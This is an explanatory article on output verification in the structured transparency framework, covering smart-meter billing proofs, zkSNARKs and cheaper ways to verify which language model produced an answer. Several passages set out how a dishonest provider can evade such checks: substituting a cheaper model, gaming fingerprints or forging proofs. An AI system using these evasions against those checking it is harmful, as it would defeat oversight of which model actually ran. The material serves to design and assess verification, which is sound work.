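# Output Verification in the Structured Transparency Framework

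## What output verification means in the framework

Structured transparency is a framework for setting and enforcing rules on who may learn what from shared information, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework in terms of information flows, which are the paths information takes from its sources, through any processing, to a recipient. For example, information flows when a hospital computes an average over its patients' records and passes it to a researcher, or when a bank converts a customer's history into a credit score. Output verification is the component of the framework that lets someone check the processing, ideally without seeing the data.

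People and institutions that could gain from pooling information often refuse, because sharing has usually meant handing over a full copy and trusting the recipient with it. The framework was meant to address this problem. The March 2024 revision of the paper keeps the definitions and examples from the 2020 text but has a new abstract and more authors. Eric Drexler, who had proposed the name "structured transparency", moved from the acknowledgements to the byline along with Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac. Drexler used the term again in a July 2024 *AI Prospects* post on security and international cooperation.

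### Four problems, five components

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) identify the copy problem as fundamental. Once a recipient has a copy of some information, the sender can no longer control its use. They consider this unsolvable and say three other problems make it worse. One is the bundling problem, which is that the fact someone wants to share usually comes with facts they would rather keep private. A barman checking whether a customer is old enough to drink sees the whole driving licence, because the customer couldn't prove their age with a date of birth cut out of the card. Another is the edit problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell.

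An outside institution with full access can police copying, bundling and editing. But that institution knows more than anyone else in the arrangement and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch it too. This is the recursive oversight problem ("recursive enforcement" in the 2024 abstract), the one output verification is meant to relieve.

The authors explain their five components by comparing them to sending a letter. The letter is the data, and carrying it from one place to another is the computation.

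| Component | What it allows | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without being able to read it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | A recipient can get a result without being able to work back to the inputs | Personal details that the writer leaves out |
| Input verification | A recipient can check where information came from, or specific facts about it | The signature |
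| Output verification | A user can check attributes of the processing | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the flow will keep to its intended use | A safe with a combination lock |

The seal is the weakest fit of the five analogies. An unbroken seal is evidence that a letter was untouched in transit, whereas output verification matters most when data is heavily processed, such as when thousands of records are reduced to one number and the recipient wants to know how it was produced.

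### What there is to verify

Trask and colleagues define output verification as the ability to verify attributes of any information processing within a flow. "Attributes" is a broad term, and people have used it to cover quite different things.

On the narrowest reading, output verification means verifying that a computation ran as specified. In the framework's example, a scientist asks a data owner, such as a hospital or a statistics office, to run an analysis on data the scientist may not see. If their institutions compete, the scientist may worry that the data owner took a shortcut or made a mistake. Output verification would prove that the result came from the computation the scientist requested, though the scientist would still have to judge whether that computation was a sensible one to request.

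Credit scoring agencies draw on court records, landlords' testimony, insurance histories and sometimes social media profiles. Lenders keep their scoring formulas secret, partly to stop customers from gaming them and partly to protect them from competitors. The authors argue that output verification could let outside auditors evaluate the fairness of a scoring algorithm while keeping it private. Here the attribute to verify is a property of the formula itself, because proof that the bank applied its formula correctly would not help an applicant whom the formula treats unfairly. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson for beginners, likewise defines output verification as checking that the outputs of a hidden flow have "the properties we want". It says that a trusted third party can inspect the hidden flow, like the official who certifies that the secret Coca-Cola recipe is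 safe, or someone can build a second private flow in which one algorithm tests another.

A third usage appears in working software. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenMined platform and assesses one demonstration of it against all five components. A data owner has some images, a data scientist has a neural network for classifying them, and neither wants to hand over everything. The data owner runs the early layers of the network, encrypts the intermediate values and sends them to the data scientist, who runs the remaining layers on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted prediction. Encryption provides input privacy, but for output verification the data owner relies on the credibility of the authority that issued the data scientist's credential. The authors concede that this "isn't fine-grained trust". It is coarser than that phrase suggests, because the credential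 certifies that its holder is a data scientist and has no bearing on what the network did with the images. The authors suggest that later schemes could track the accuracy and performance of models.

"Output verification" can refer to three claims: that a computation ran as specified, that it has a property people want, and that somebody respectable vouches for it. One can easily be true without the others. A scoring formula can run exactly as written and still discriminate, and a bank can pass a fairness audit with one formula but score its customers with another. Checking the second claim can also depend on checking the first, because a fairness test on a hidden algorithm is itself a computation. An auditor who cannot inspect the algorithm needs assurance that the test ran as specified, and on the algorithm the bank actually uses. Without that assurance, the auditor has to trust the bank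 about the fairness result.

The obvious tool for giving such assurance is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Trask and colleagues list it under input verification, next to digital signatures and public-key infrastructure. They name no specific tool under output verification, referring only to "technical tools" used together with input privacy techniques and to research on fairness and accountability in machine learning. The two components are not sharply distinct. Their simplest example of input verification is an election in which the authority publishes the total with cryptographic evidence that it includes each ballot, and that evidence concerns the count as much as the ballots.

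### The argument for auditing without access

The case for output verification rests on a short argument, which the authors illustrate with a tax auditor who has to go through a firm's cash flows in detail to find out whether there was fraud. In steps:

1. An auditor normally has to examine data in order to check what someone did with it.
2. Anyone with that access can misuse it, so more oversight means more exposure.
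3. Private computation can give the auditor the result of a targeted test, plus evidence that the test ran correctly, and nothing more.
4. Oversight can therefore grow without the added exposure.

The authors expect this conclusion to lead to more precise and larger-scale auditing, new checks and balances, and even a fairer distribution of power. Lawyers and cryptographers have since applied a closely related argument to many more cases. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti et al., 2022) counts Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, among its authors. It uses the term "verification dilemma" for the choice between disclosing more than the other side needs to know and disclosing nothing, which means losing the loan, the deal or the lawsuit.

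Their cases support the premise that access is dangerous. In one, TargetSmart, a campaign data firm, showed its source code and client information to an investment firm that had asked for them for due diligence. According to TargetSmart's later complaint, the investor was acting for its chief competitor and passed the material on, in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. The victim of such a breach can seek damages afterwards, but they do not undo the disclosure.

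Whether auditors have to see the data depends on whether they already know what to test for. A tax auditor who knows the pattern of a certain fraud can have a program search the ledger for it without seeing the ledger. But an auditor has to see the ledger to notice by chance that three suppliers share an address and wonder why. Bamberger and colleagues list the loss of such unplanned discoveries among the drawbacks of zero-knowledge methods, and add that narrower disclosure can make ordinary mistakes harder to find and correct.

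Their best illustration is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program for analysing mixed DNA samples that the New York City medical examiner's office began using in criminal cases in 2011. The office refused to show defence lawyers the source code until a federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016. A defence expert, reading the code without looking for any particular function, then found an undisclosed one that discarded data in certain circumstances, and argued that someone must have added it after the regulator had approved the program. If the expert was right about the timing, output verification could have exposed the change years earlier, because the prosecution would have had to prove that the approved program produced each result it presented. If the function had been in the approved version all along, every proof would have succeeded without revealing the function.

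Private testing, the most important step, works only under conditions that Bamberger and colleagues spell out. The data must be well defined, and the parties must agree beforehand on exactly what the proof will establish. Something outside the proof, such as a contract, an auditor or a court order, must also tie the data in the proof to the real object of the dispute. Otherwise, the prover can run the test on false data and produce a valid but meaningless proof, as when a firm with two sets of books runs the fraud test on the clean set.

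Someone also has to choose the test. A firm that chooses its own fraud test can choose one it will pass. Letting a tax authority run any test it wants is no safer, because the results reveal information about the firm's records. If the authority can ask whether a payment exceeds any given amount, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to determine a payment of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar. By repeating this for every payment, the authority can reconstruct the ledger without opening it. Bamberger and colleagues warn that many checks together can leak information in this way. The framework's remedy is output privacy, chiefly differential privacy, which adds noise to results and strictly limits what they reveal about any one record. This works well for population statistics but poorly for fraud detection, because noise strong enough to hide any single payment will also hide a single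 fraudulent one.

A better answer is to give the choice to neither side. Bamberger and colleagues sketch how this might work for the IRS, the US tax agency, which was accused of bias after a 2013 report found that it was using phrases such as "tea party" to select non-profit groups' applications for extra review. Publishing the selection rules would help cheats avoid them. Under the proposal, a review board would set a public procedure for certifying selection algorithms, and each audit decision would come with a zero-knowledge proof that a certified algorithm had made it. The algorithm and the data would stay secret. The board would have to define even-handedness in advance, in terms a computer can apply. Bamberger and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it brings into the open a policy decision that an agency employee might otherwise make unnoticed, but they also recognise that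 an early commitment is hard to correct if the procedure turns out to be wrong.

The last gap is who may change the arrangement once it is running, which the framework leaves to flow governance. OpenMined describes schemes in which several parties each hold a share of the encrypted data and nothing can happen to it unless all of them, or a set majority, agree. OpenMined calls this a genuine solution to recursive oversight, but it works only as long as the parties do not collude, and somebody has to pick them. Bluemke and colleagues write in one place that output verification is relevant for "reducing" the recursive oversight problem and a few lines later that its tools can "overcome" it. "Reducing" is more accurate, because the arrangement still requires trust in those who chose the test, supplied the data and can change the rules. However, the auditor no longer holds the data, which is a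 large gain where a leak would be damaging.

Trask and colleagues warn that people could be harmed even if every component of the framework worked as intended. Someone could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption and differential privacy, then use what it learned to manipulate those same people. Trask and colleagues describe their tools as "morally agnostic" and say that one must ask whom any ideal information flow is ideal for.

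### Smart meters

In the framework, not every flow needs all five components. The paper gives the smart electricity meter as an example of a flow that can do without verification. Detailed readings could help save energy and money, but they also reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching. Input privacy, output privacy and flow governance would address this privacy problem. The paper calls input and output verification "likely unnecessary" because no party has any incentive to poison the data or the computation.

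People have an incentive to tamper with meters, because the meter also determines the bill. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, obtained an FBI bulletin of May 2010 about a utility in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were reprogramming household meters for $300 to $1,000 each, and commercial ones for about $3,000, through an optical port meant for technicians. An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75 percent. In a spot check, the utility found that about 10 percent of meters had been altered, and the FBI put the possible loss at $400 million a year. The bulletin came ten years before the 2020 paper, and the trade continues. In June 2026 the Greek authorities broke up a ring that hacked digital meters to make them record lower consumption, according to AlphaTV's *Ρευματοκλοπές κατά παραγγελία* (2026);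 Δούνης (2026), in *Θεσσαλονίκη*, put the alleged damage at more than €9 million. In South Africa, theft, tampering and a hacked vending system cost the utility Eskom R6.6 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Mawson (2026) in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*, though that sum includes cruder kinds of theft.

The example was meant for energy-saving services, not billing, and nobody gains by corrupting a study of energy use. But the same meter serves both purposes, so a customer who lowers the readings to save money also unintentionally gives the study false readings.

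Meter fraud of this kind attacks the input, so it mainly shows why input verification is needed. Output verification is needed because of the privacy measures themselves. A utility that collects every reading can calculate the bill itself. If the readings stay in the home, someone there has to calculate the bill, and that person benefits from understating it. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) presents a protocol for this situation. The first security property it requires is integrity, meaning that the provider must have assurance that the user reports correct results.

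In their scheme the provider signs a pricing policy Υ, which turns a consumption reading and other details, such as the time of day, into a price. The meter signs each reading in the form of a commitment, a short value that binds its maker to the reading without revealing it, and numbers the readings in order. The customer's own device, which may be no more than a web browser, then computes

fee = Σᵢ Υ(consᵢ, otherᵢ)

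over all the readings i in the billing period. It sends the provider the fee, the signed commitments, a commitment to each price, and a zero-knowledge proof that each price follows from its reading under Υ. The provider checks the signatures and the proofs, adds up the committed prices without opening them, and compares the total with the fee. The numbering shows whether the customer left any readings out. The protection runs both ways, since the provider cannot demand more than the policy allows, and it learns only the fee as long as it does not collude with the meter.

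This is output verification in the narrow sense, with a working protocol, a decade before the framework named it. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) followed with a second design that also uses zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that private billing requires. *A Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Billing Protocol with Dynamic Tariff Policy Adjustment* (2025) replaces the heavier cryptography with a method that disguises the individual readings. Rial and Danezis acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a meter that shows signs of any tampering. The FBI bulletin noted that reprogramming through the optical port left the meter physically intact. If a meter altered in that way still signed its readings, it would sign the low ones too, and the proof for the resulting bill would pass.

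## How a recipient can check a computation without seeing the data

Running a language model takes far more computation than calculating a smart-meter bill, which is a sum over a list of readings. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 7 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, as Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*. Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing one.

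### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to test a claim that C = AB. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Working from right to left, the verifier only ever multiplies a matrix by a single column, never by another matrix. Take these matrices:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
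```

Suppose the prover sends a product C with 51 in place of 50. If the verifier picks r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so the verifier rejects C. If the verifier picks r = (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr equal (19, 43), so the verifier accepts the false product. This second check uses only the first column of C, so a prover who knew r in advance could put anything in the second column and still pass. The prover must therefore commit to C before learning r.

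How often a false product passes depends on how many values the entries of r can take. Let the verifier draw each entry uniformly from a finite field F, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. If C is wrong, then D = C − AB has some non-zero entry dᵢⱼ. Entry i of Dr is the sum of dᵢₖrₖ over all k, and whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of rⱼ makes that sum zero. So for a false product

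Pr[A(Br) = Cr] ≤ 1/|F|

The University of Washington notes *Lecture 13* use the same argument for challenges made of zeros and ones, where the chance that a wrong product passes is bounded only by 1/2. With challenges drawn from a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that chance is negligible. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying a product without randomness, and faster than multiplying the matrices, as a longstanding challenge.

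The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For n × n matrices, that takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ to compute the full product by the schoolbook method. In the example above, the check takes more work than redoing the computation, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. But at n = 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, it takes 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

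Freivalds' check saves work, but the verifier must see A, B and C in full. In a neural network, A might be a company's secret weights and B might encode a patient's record. Reading every weight is also a lot of work for a large model. A zkSNARK avoids both problems. It is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends as a single message and the verifier can check with little computation.

### From a random check to a zkSNARK

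The prover starts by committing to the model's weights. One simple commitment is a Merkle tree, built with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking value. The prover hashes each weight, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of the results, until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. Nobody knows how to find two sets of weights with the same final hash, so the prover can't swap the model later. To reveal one weight out of 7 billion, the prover sends it with 33 hashes from the tree, and the verifier recomputes the final hash and checks that it matches the published one. Many zkSNARKs instead use a polynomial commitment, which binds the prover to a polynomial and lets the prover show the polynomial's value at any point the verifier picks.

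Next the prover writes the computation as equations over a finite field. For a matrix product, it helps to turn each matrix into a polynomial that takes the matrix's entries as its values at 0 and 1:

A(x, z) = 1 + 2x + z

B(z, y) = 5 + 2z + y

Here A(1, 0) = 3 is the entry in the second row and first column of A. The product becomes

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

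If the entry were 51 instead of 50, the last term would be 5xy. The true and false polynomials would differ by xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. One wrong entry therefore changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, so checking a single random point will very probably reveal the error.

Say the verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3. The false polynomial gives 106 and the true one 100, but the verifier doesn't know the true value and has to test whether A(2, 0)·B(0, 3) + A(2, 1)·B(1, 3) really equals 106. The sumcheck protocol does this without adding up the terms. The prover sends a polynomial g(z), which should equal A(2, z)·B(z, 3). An honest prover would send

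g(z) = (5 + z)(8 + 2z) = 40 + 18z + 2z²

for which g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. A prover defending 106 has to send something else, such as 43 + 18z + 2z². The verifier then picks a random z, say 4. The false polynomial gives 147, but A(2, 4)·B(4, 3) = 9 × 16 = 144, which exposes the lie. Two different quadratics agree on at most two points, so a false g survives with probability at most 2/|F|.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, x, y and z each become 12 variables, one per binary digit of the row or column number. Sumcheck then takes 12 rounds, each replacing one of the z variables with a random number. The total chance of missing an error is at most 48/|F|, which is less than one in 10³⁶ for a field of 2¹²⁸ elements. After the last round, the verifier needs only one value of A and one of B. If A holds the weights, the prover supplies A's value with evidence that it matches the commitment.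 If B is the output of the previous layer, B's value becomes the next claim to check, and so on back to the input. The best-known protocol that works backwards like this is GKR, named after its inventors' initials.

So far the verifier has to be present to pick the challenges. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this requirement by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the commitments, the claimed result and all earlier messages. Changing any of these changes the challenge, so the prover can't learn a challenge first and then tailor the claim to it. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check later. However, the prover can still try different messages in private until one produces a challenge that lets a false claim pass. This would take only a few attempts if the challenges were pairs of zeros and ones, so they have to be drawn from a very large field.

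These messages still leak information, because the coefficients 40, 18 and 2 depend on the weights and the data. To prevent this, the prover can send commitments to the coefficients and prove that they satisfy the verifier's equations. Alternatively, the prover can mask each polynomial by adding a random one that it committed to beforehand. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* gives full constructions and other ways to build a zkSNARK.

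A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if a false claim passes with at most negligible probability, however the prover tries to cheat. It is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only that the claim is true could have produced messages that look the same. Freivalds' check is complete, and it is sound over a large field, but it isn't zero-knowledge.

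The soundness of a zkSNARK depends on the assumption that the prover lacks the computing power to break the commitments, among others. Cryptographers have also proved Fiat–Shamir sound on the assumption that the hash behaves like a perfectly random function. No real hash function does, but for a long time the only protocols known to fail for this reason were ones that researchers had designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found such a failure in a standard GKR-based protocol that people use in practice. Whatever hash function the protocol uses, they can construct a computation and a valid-looking proof of a false statement about that computation. They can also rewrite any computation so that it still does the same thing but lets a prover produce a valid-looking proof of any output.

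This attack requires equations designed to allow it, so it doesn't make every GKR-based proof worthless. But a verifier should not let the prover write the equations unsupervised, even if they compute the right function. An accidental error in how the verifier's software derives a single challenge can also let a prover forge proofs, and an error in the equations can make a valid proof apply to the wrong computation.

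### Why rounding and non-linear steps are costly

Finite fields suit addition and multiplication, but neural networks also round numbers and apply non-linear functions. One of the simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A finite field has no negative numbers. Modulo 101, for example, −5 is the same as 96. To show that a 16-bit number is not negative, the prover typically has to split it into bits, prove that b(b − 1) = 0 for each bit b, so that b can only be 0 or 1, and prove that the bits make up the number. This takes 17 equations for a check that a processor does in one step. Rounding also requires splitting a number into bits. To divide x by 256 and drop the remainder, the prover writes x = 256q + s and uses the bits of s to prove that it lies between 0 and 255. Newer systems often replace the bits with a lookup in a table of permitted values,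 which takes less work but still adds some at every such step.

Matrix products avoid most of this overhead because sumcheck handles all their entries together. Even so, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical proving overhead of SNARKs at 1,000 times or more. It reports that proving one run of Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds with zkLLM, a system built for language models.

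A less obvious drawback is also that the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas models normally run on floating-point numbers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) argue in *TOPLOC* that this conversion lowers the model's quality and rules out the fast software that providers normally use. The customer then gets a guarantee about a slightly different model from the one the provider normally runs, unless the provider serves the whole-number version to everyone.

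### Cheaper methods

Several other methods avoid most of the cost of a zkSNARK. Each gives up some secrecy or asks the verifier to trust something else.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What others see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkSNARK | Cryptographic assumptions, correct code | Only that the claim is true | Very high for the prover, low for the verifier |
| Re-running the work | The verifier's own hardware | The verifier sees the weights and the input | Up to one more full run |
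| Activation fingerprints | Thresholds based on experiments | The verifier sees the weights and the input | Very low for the provider, one fast pass for the verifier |
| Opening parts of a committed trace | Experiments on likely ways of cheating | The verifier sees some weights and intermediate values | Milliseconds for the prover, megabytes to send |
| Multi-party computation with hidden tests | At least one server, and whoever prepared the tests | The servers see the weights but not the prompt | High, but well below a zkSNARK |
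| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the attested code, physical security | Nothing outside the protected machine | Close to an ordinary run |

Re-running the computation is the simplest method, and it also appears in proposals for policing data centres. Its main technical difficulty is that two honest runs may not match exactly. Graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. A small early difference can grow as it passes through the model's layers. If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, the verifier can do much less work. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which servers that disagree narrow down their dispute step by step until the verifier can tell which one is right. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

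TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, checks a computation by re-running it while tolerating rounding differences. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest of the roughly 4,096 values in the network's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. The provider then stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these values. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full layer over the same 32 tokens. The verifier later runs the same model on the prompt and answer and compares the largest values with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass.

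Ong and colleagues tried the method on different GPUs and with different software for one part of the model. In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. At least 67 differed when the provider secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when the provider used another model. With a threshold of 38, the method classified every case correctly. They chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, which makes the result less impressive, but the gap between honest and dishonest runs is wide. The gap is much narrower when the provider runs the model at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

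Checking is fast because the large model can process a finished answer in one pass, but this also creates a bigger weakness. A dishonest provider can generate the answer with a small, cheap model, then run the large model over it once to obtain a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint is evidence that the large model processed the answer, but not that it generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this substitution.

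In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier does not need to run the model. The prover puts every intermediate value of the run into a Merkle tree and sends the final hash as a commitment. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The prover reveals that neuron's value, its inputs and the relevant weights, with evidence that they match its commitments, and the verifier recomputes the value. The verifier then picks one of the inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the model's input. The verifier follows this path because, in their experiments, a substitute model differed from the real one mostly in the late layers, so checking neurons picked at random from the whole network would often miss the substitution.

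Committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes to zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. The protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because it reveals the values along the path. It reliably distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces by optimisation, and none of the forgeries came close to passing on any of about 3.5 million paths.

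These are only the attacks that Anchuri and colleagues thought of. A subtler prover could change one value in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and a check of one random path would miss the change with a probability of at least 4,095 in 4,096. In the sumcheck example, one wrong entry changed the polynomial almost everywhere, but in a plain trace the error stays in one place. The verifier would need to check about 12,300 queries to have a 95 percent chance of catching a prover who cheats this way every time. Anchuri and colleagues argue that this can be enough when a provider answers a huge number of queries and faces penalties for cheating, but they leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. Their method doesn't help someone who needs to rely on one particular answer.

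Unlike fingerprints and trace openings, secure multi-party computation hides the prompt from the provider by splitting the data between several servers. A user might split the number 7 into 100 and −93 and give one part to each of two servers. If both multiply by a public weight of 3, they get 300 and −279, which add up to 21, and neither server can recover the 7 from its own part. (Real protocols draw the parts at random from a finite field.) ReLU is harder because neither part shows whether the total is positive, so the servers have to communicate and use more computationally demanding cryptography. Such non-linear steps are also demanding in a zkSNARK.

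Privacy alone doesn't stop the servers from running the wrong model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use privacy to hide a test in the prompt. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions, arranged so that they and the real prompt don't affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the model's correct output for these tokens. The servers can't tell them from the rest of the prompt, so if a server substitutes another model, its output for the tokens won't match the stored output. Honest runs differed from the stored output by at most 11 on the paper's distance measure, whereas even one step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471.

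A server could still skip part of the work. If it leaves out one of 131 tokens, 128 of them real, the hidden test will fail to detect the omission 98 percent of the time. A second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 possible random disturbances to every real token and has the user check that it can be recovered from the output. Recovery works about 99 percent of the time for each token, but the user has to recover the disturbance at every token. By the formula that Pal and colleagues give, an honest server would fail on about 72 percent of 128-token prompts. The user would have to tolerate some errors, which makes it easier for a server to skip work undetected. The second version took 22 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 for zkLLM. It assumes that the weights are public and that the servers don't all collude, since together they could reconstruct the prompt.

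Hardware attestation relies on trust in a chip. The provider runs the model in a protected machine whose memory the provider's other software can't read, and the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code that is running. The user checks this against the published fingerprint of the source code before sending an encrypted prompt. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips with this feature. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the feature for private inference. Because the model runs as normal software, the provider doesn't have to compute a proof, which makes attestation the most practical of these methods for large models whose owners want to keep the weights secret.

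But a certificate shows only which code is running, not whether the code is any good. Miller describes two providers that suffered breaches in 2026. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked, but the software inside had a flaw that let an attacker run malicious code. The certificate also depends on the chip maker's signing keys, so the user has to trust the chip maker to protect them and not to sign false statements. Pal and colleagues suggest adding their hidden tests to attested machines partly to reduce this dependence on the chip maker. The provider also usually has the machine in its own building, and anyone with physical access who extracts a key from the chip can sign a certificate for code that never ran.

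## Checking claims about AI models: which model ran and what an audit found

A proof or an attestation can only support a claim that is precise enough to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, April 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. "Our model is safe" hardly qualifies unless someone specifies what would count against it. A zkSNARK can in principle verify more specific claims, such as "the model with this fingerprint answered 870 of these 1,000 questions correctly" and "the same model wrote the reply you just received".

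Claims about AI models can mislead even when nobody fakes a result. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and pointed to its high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's later statement that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The votes were therefore for a different model from the one people could download.

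Bluemke and colleagues describe two relevant uses of output verification. In the first, which resembles the framework's example of a scientist and a data owner, a researcher wants to evaluate a private model, and the model's owner has to show that it ran exactly the code the researcher requested. The researcher also needs to know which version of the model the code ran on, because even an unaltered test would be of little use if the owner ran it on a specially prepared model. Bluemke and colleagues class this check of the model version as input verification.

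The second use comes after deployment, when people want to know whether the model answering them is the one the auditors examined. Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted registry of models, audits and findings, with cryptographic evidence that a prediction came from a registered model. For example, the developer of an education app could check that the version it uses is approved to interact with children. Providers update their models often, so auditors would have to re-approve them quickly after small changes.

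The proof of a test result and the proof of each reply can both include the same commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights, so people can check that the model that was tested is the one replying. With Llama 4 Maverick, the fingerprint of the ranked version would not have matched that of the public weights, though someone would still have had to compare the two.

### Proving a benchmark score

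South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a working system for this that accepts many kinds of model. The provider converts a model from ONNX, a standard file format, into equations. For each test question, the provider runs the model as usual, then makes a zkSNARK proof that weights with a certain hash give that answer. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all use the same hash, and calculate the score. A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produce it.

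If the provider publishes all these proofs, it also publishes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. A further proof can hide the answers and reveal only the score, but then outsiders can't check the answers for problems that the score doesn't show. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that is much more accurate for white and male faces, a difference that its overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

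The time and storage needed for proofs limited the system to very small models. A network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per proof. A language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) to prove a single next token, and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte key file. At that speed, a multiple-choice test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days if the proofs ran one after another. An image generator with four times as many parameters as the language model took only 142 seconds, because proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. Checking a proof never took more than 3 seconds.

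South and colleagues call their system "extremely slow" and suggest that providers send the reply first and the proof later, which they acknowledge slightly weakens the guarantee. A later proof shows that the provider has a model that can produce the reply, but a cheaper model might have written it, as is also possible with TOPLOC's fingerprints. The user loses nothing if the audited model could have given only that reply to the prompt.

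### From tiny models to 400 billion parameters

By late 2026, researchers had proved inference for a model more than a million times larger. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted a DeepSeek model to a system with constant-size proofs, and DeepProve (2026) extended proofs to every token generated for a prompt. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, but the preprint does not describe its experimental set-up. Bing-Jyue Chen, a developer of the ZKTorch proof compiler, discussed the narrowing gap between inference and proving at a workshop covered in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The report calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

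The table gives some published speeds. Those for zkLLM, zkGPT and Sable come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and those for VerInf and FlashProve come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The speeds are not directly comparable because the hardware and the length of the text differ.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, used by South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250 thousand | 46 minutes for one token |
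| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 124 million | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| zkLLM | Language models of up to 13 billion parameters | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a small DGX Spark computer |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one H100 GPU |

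FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) cites two threats as motivation: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with tokens on their way to the user.

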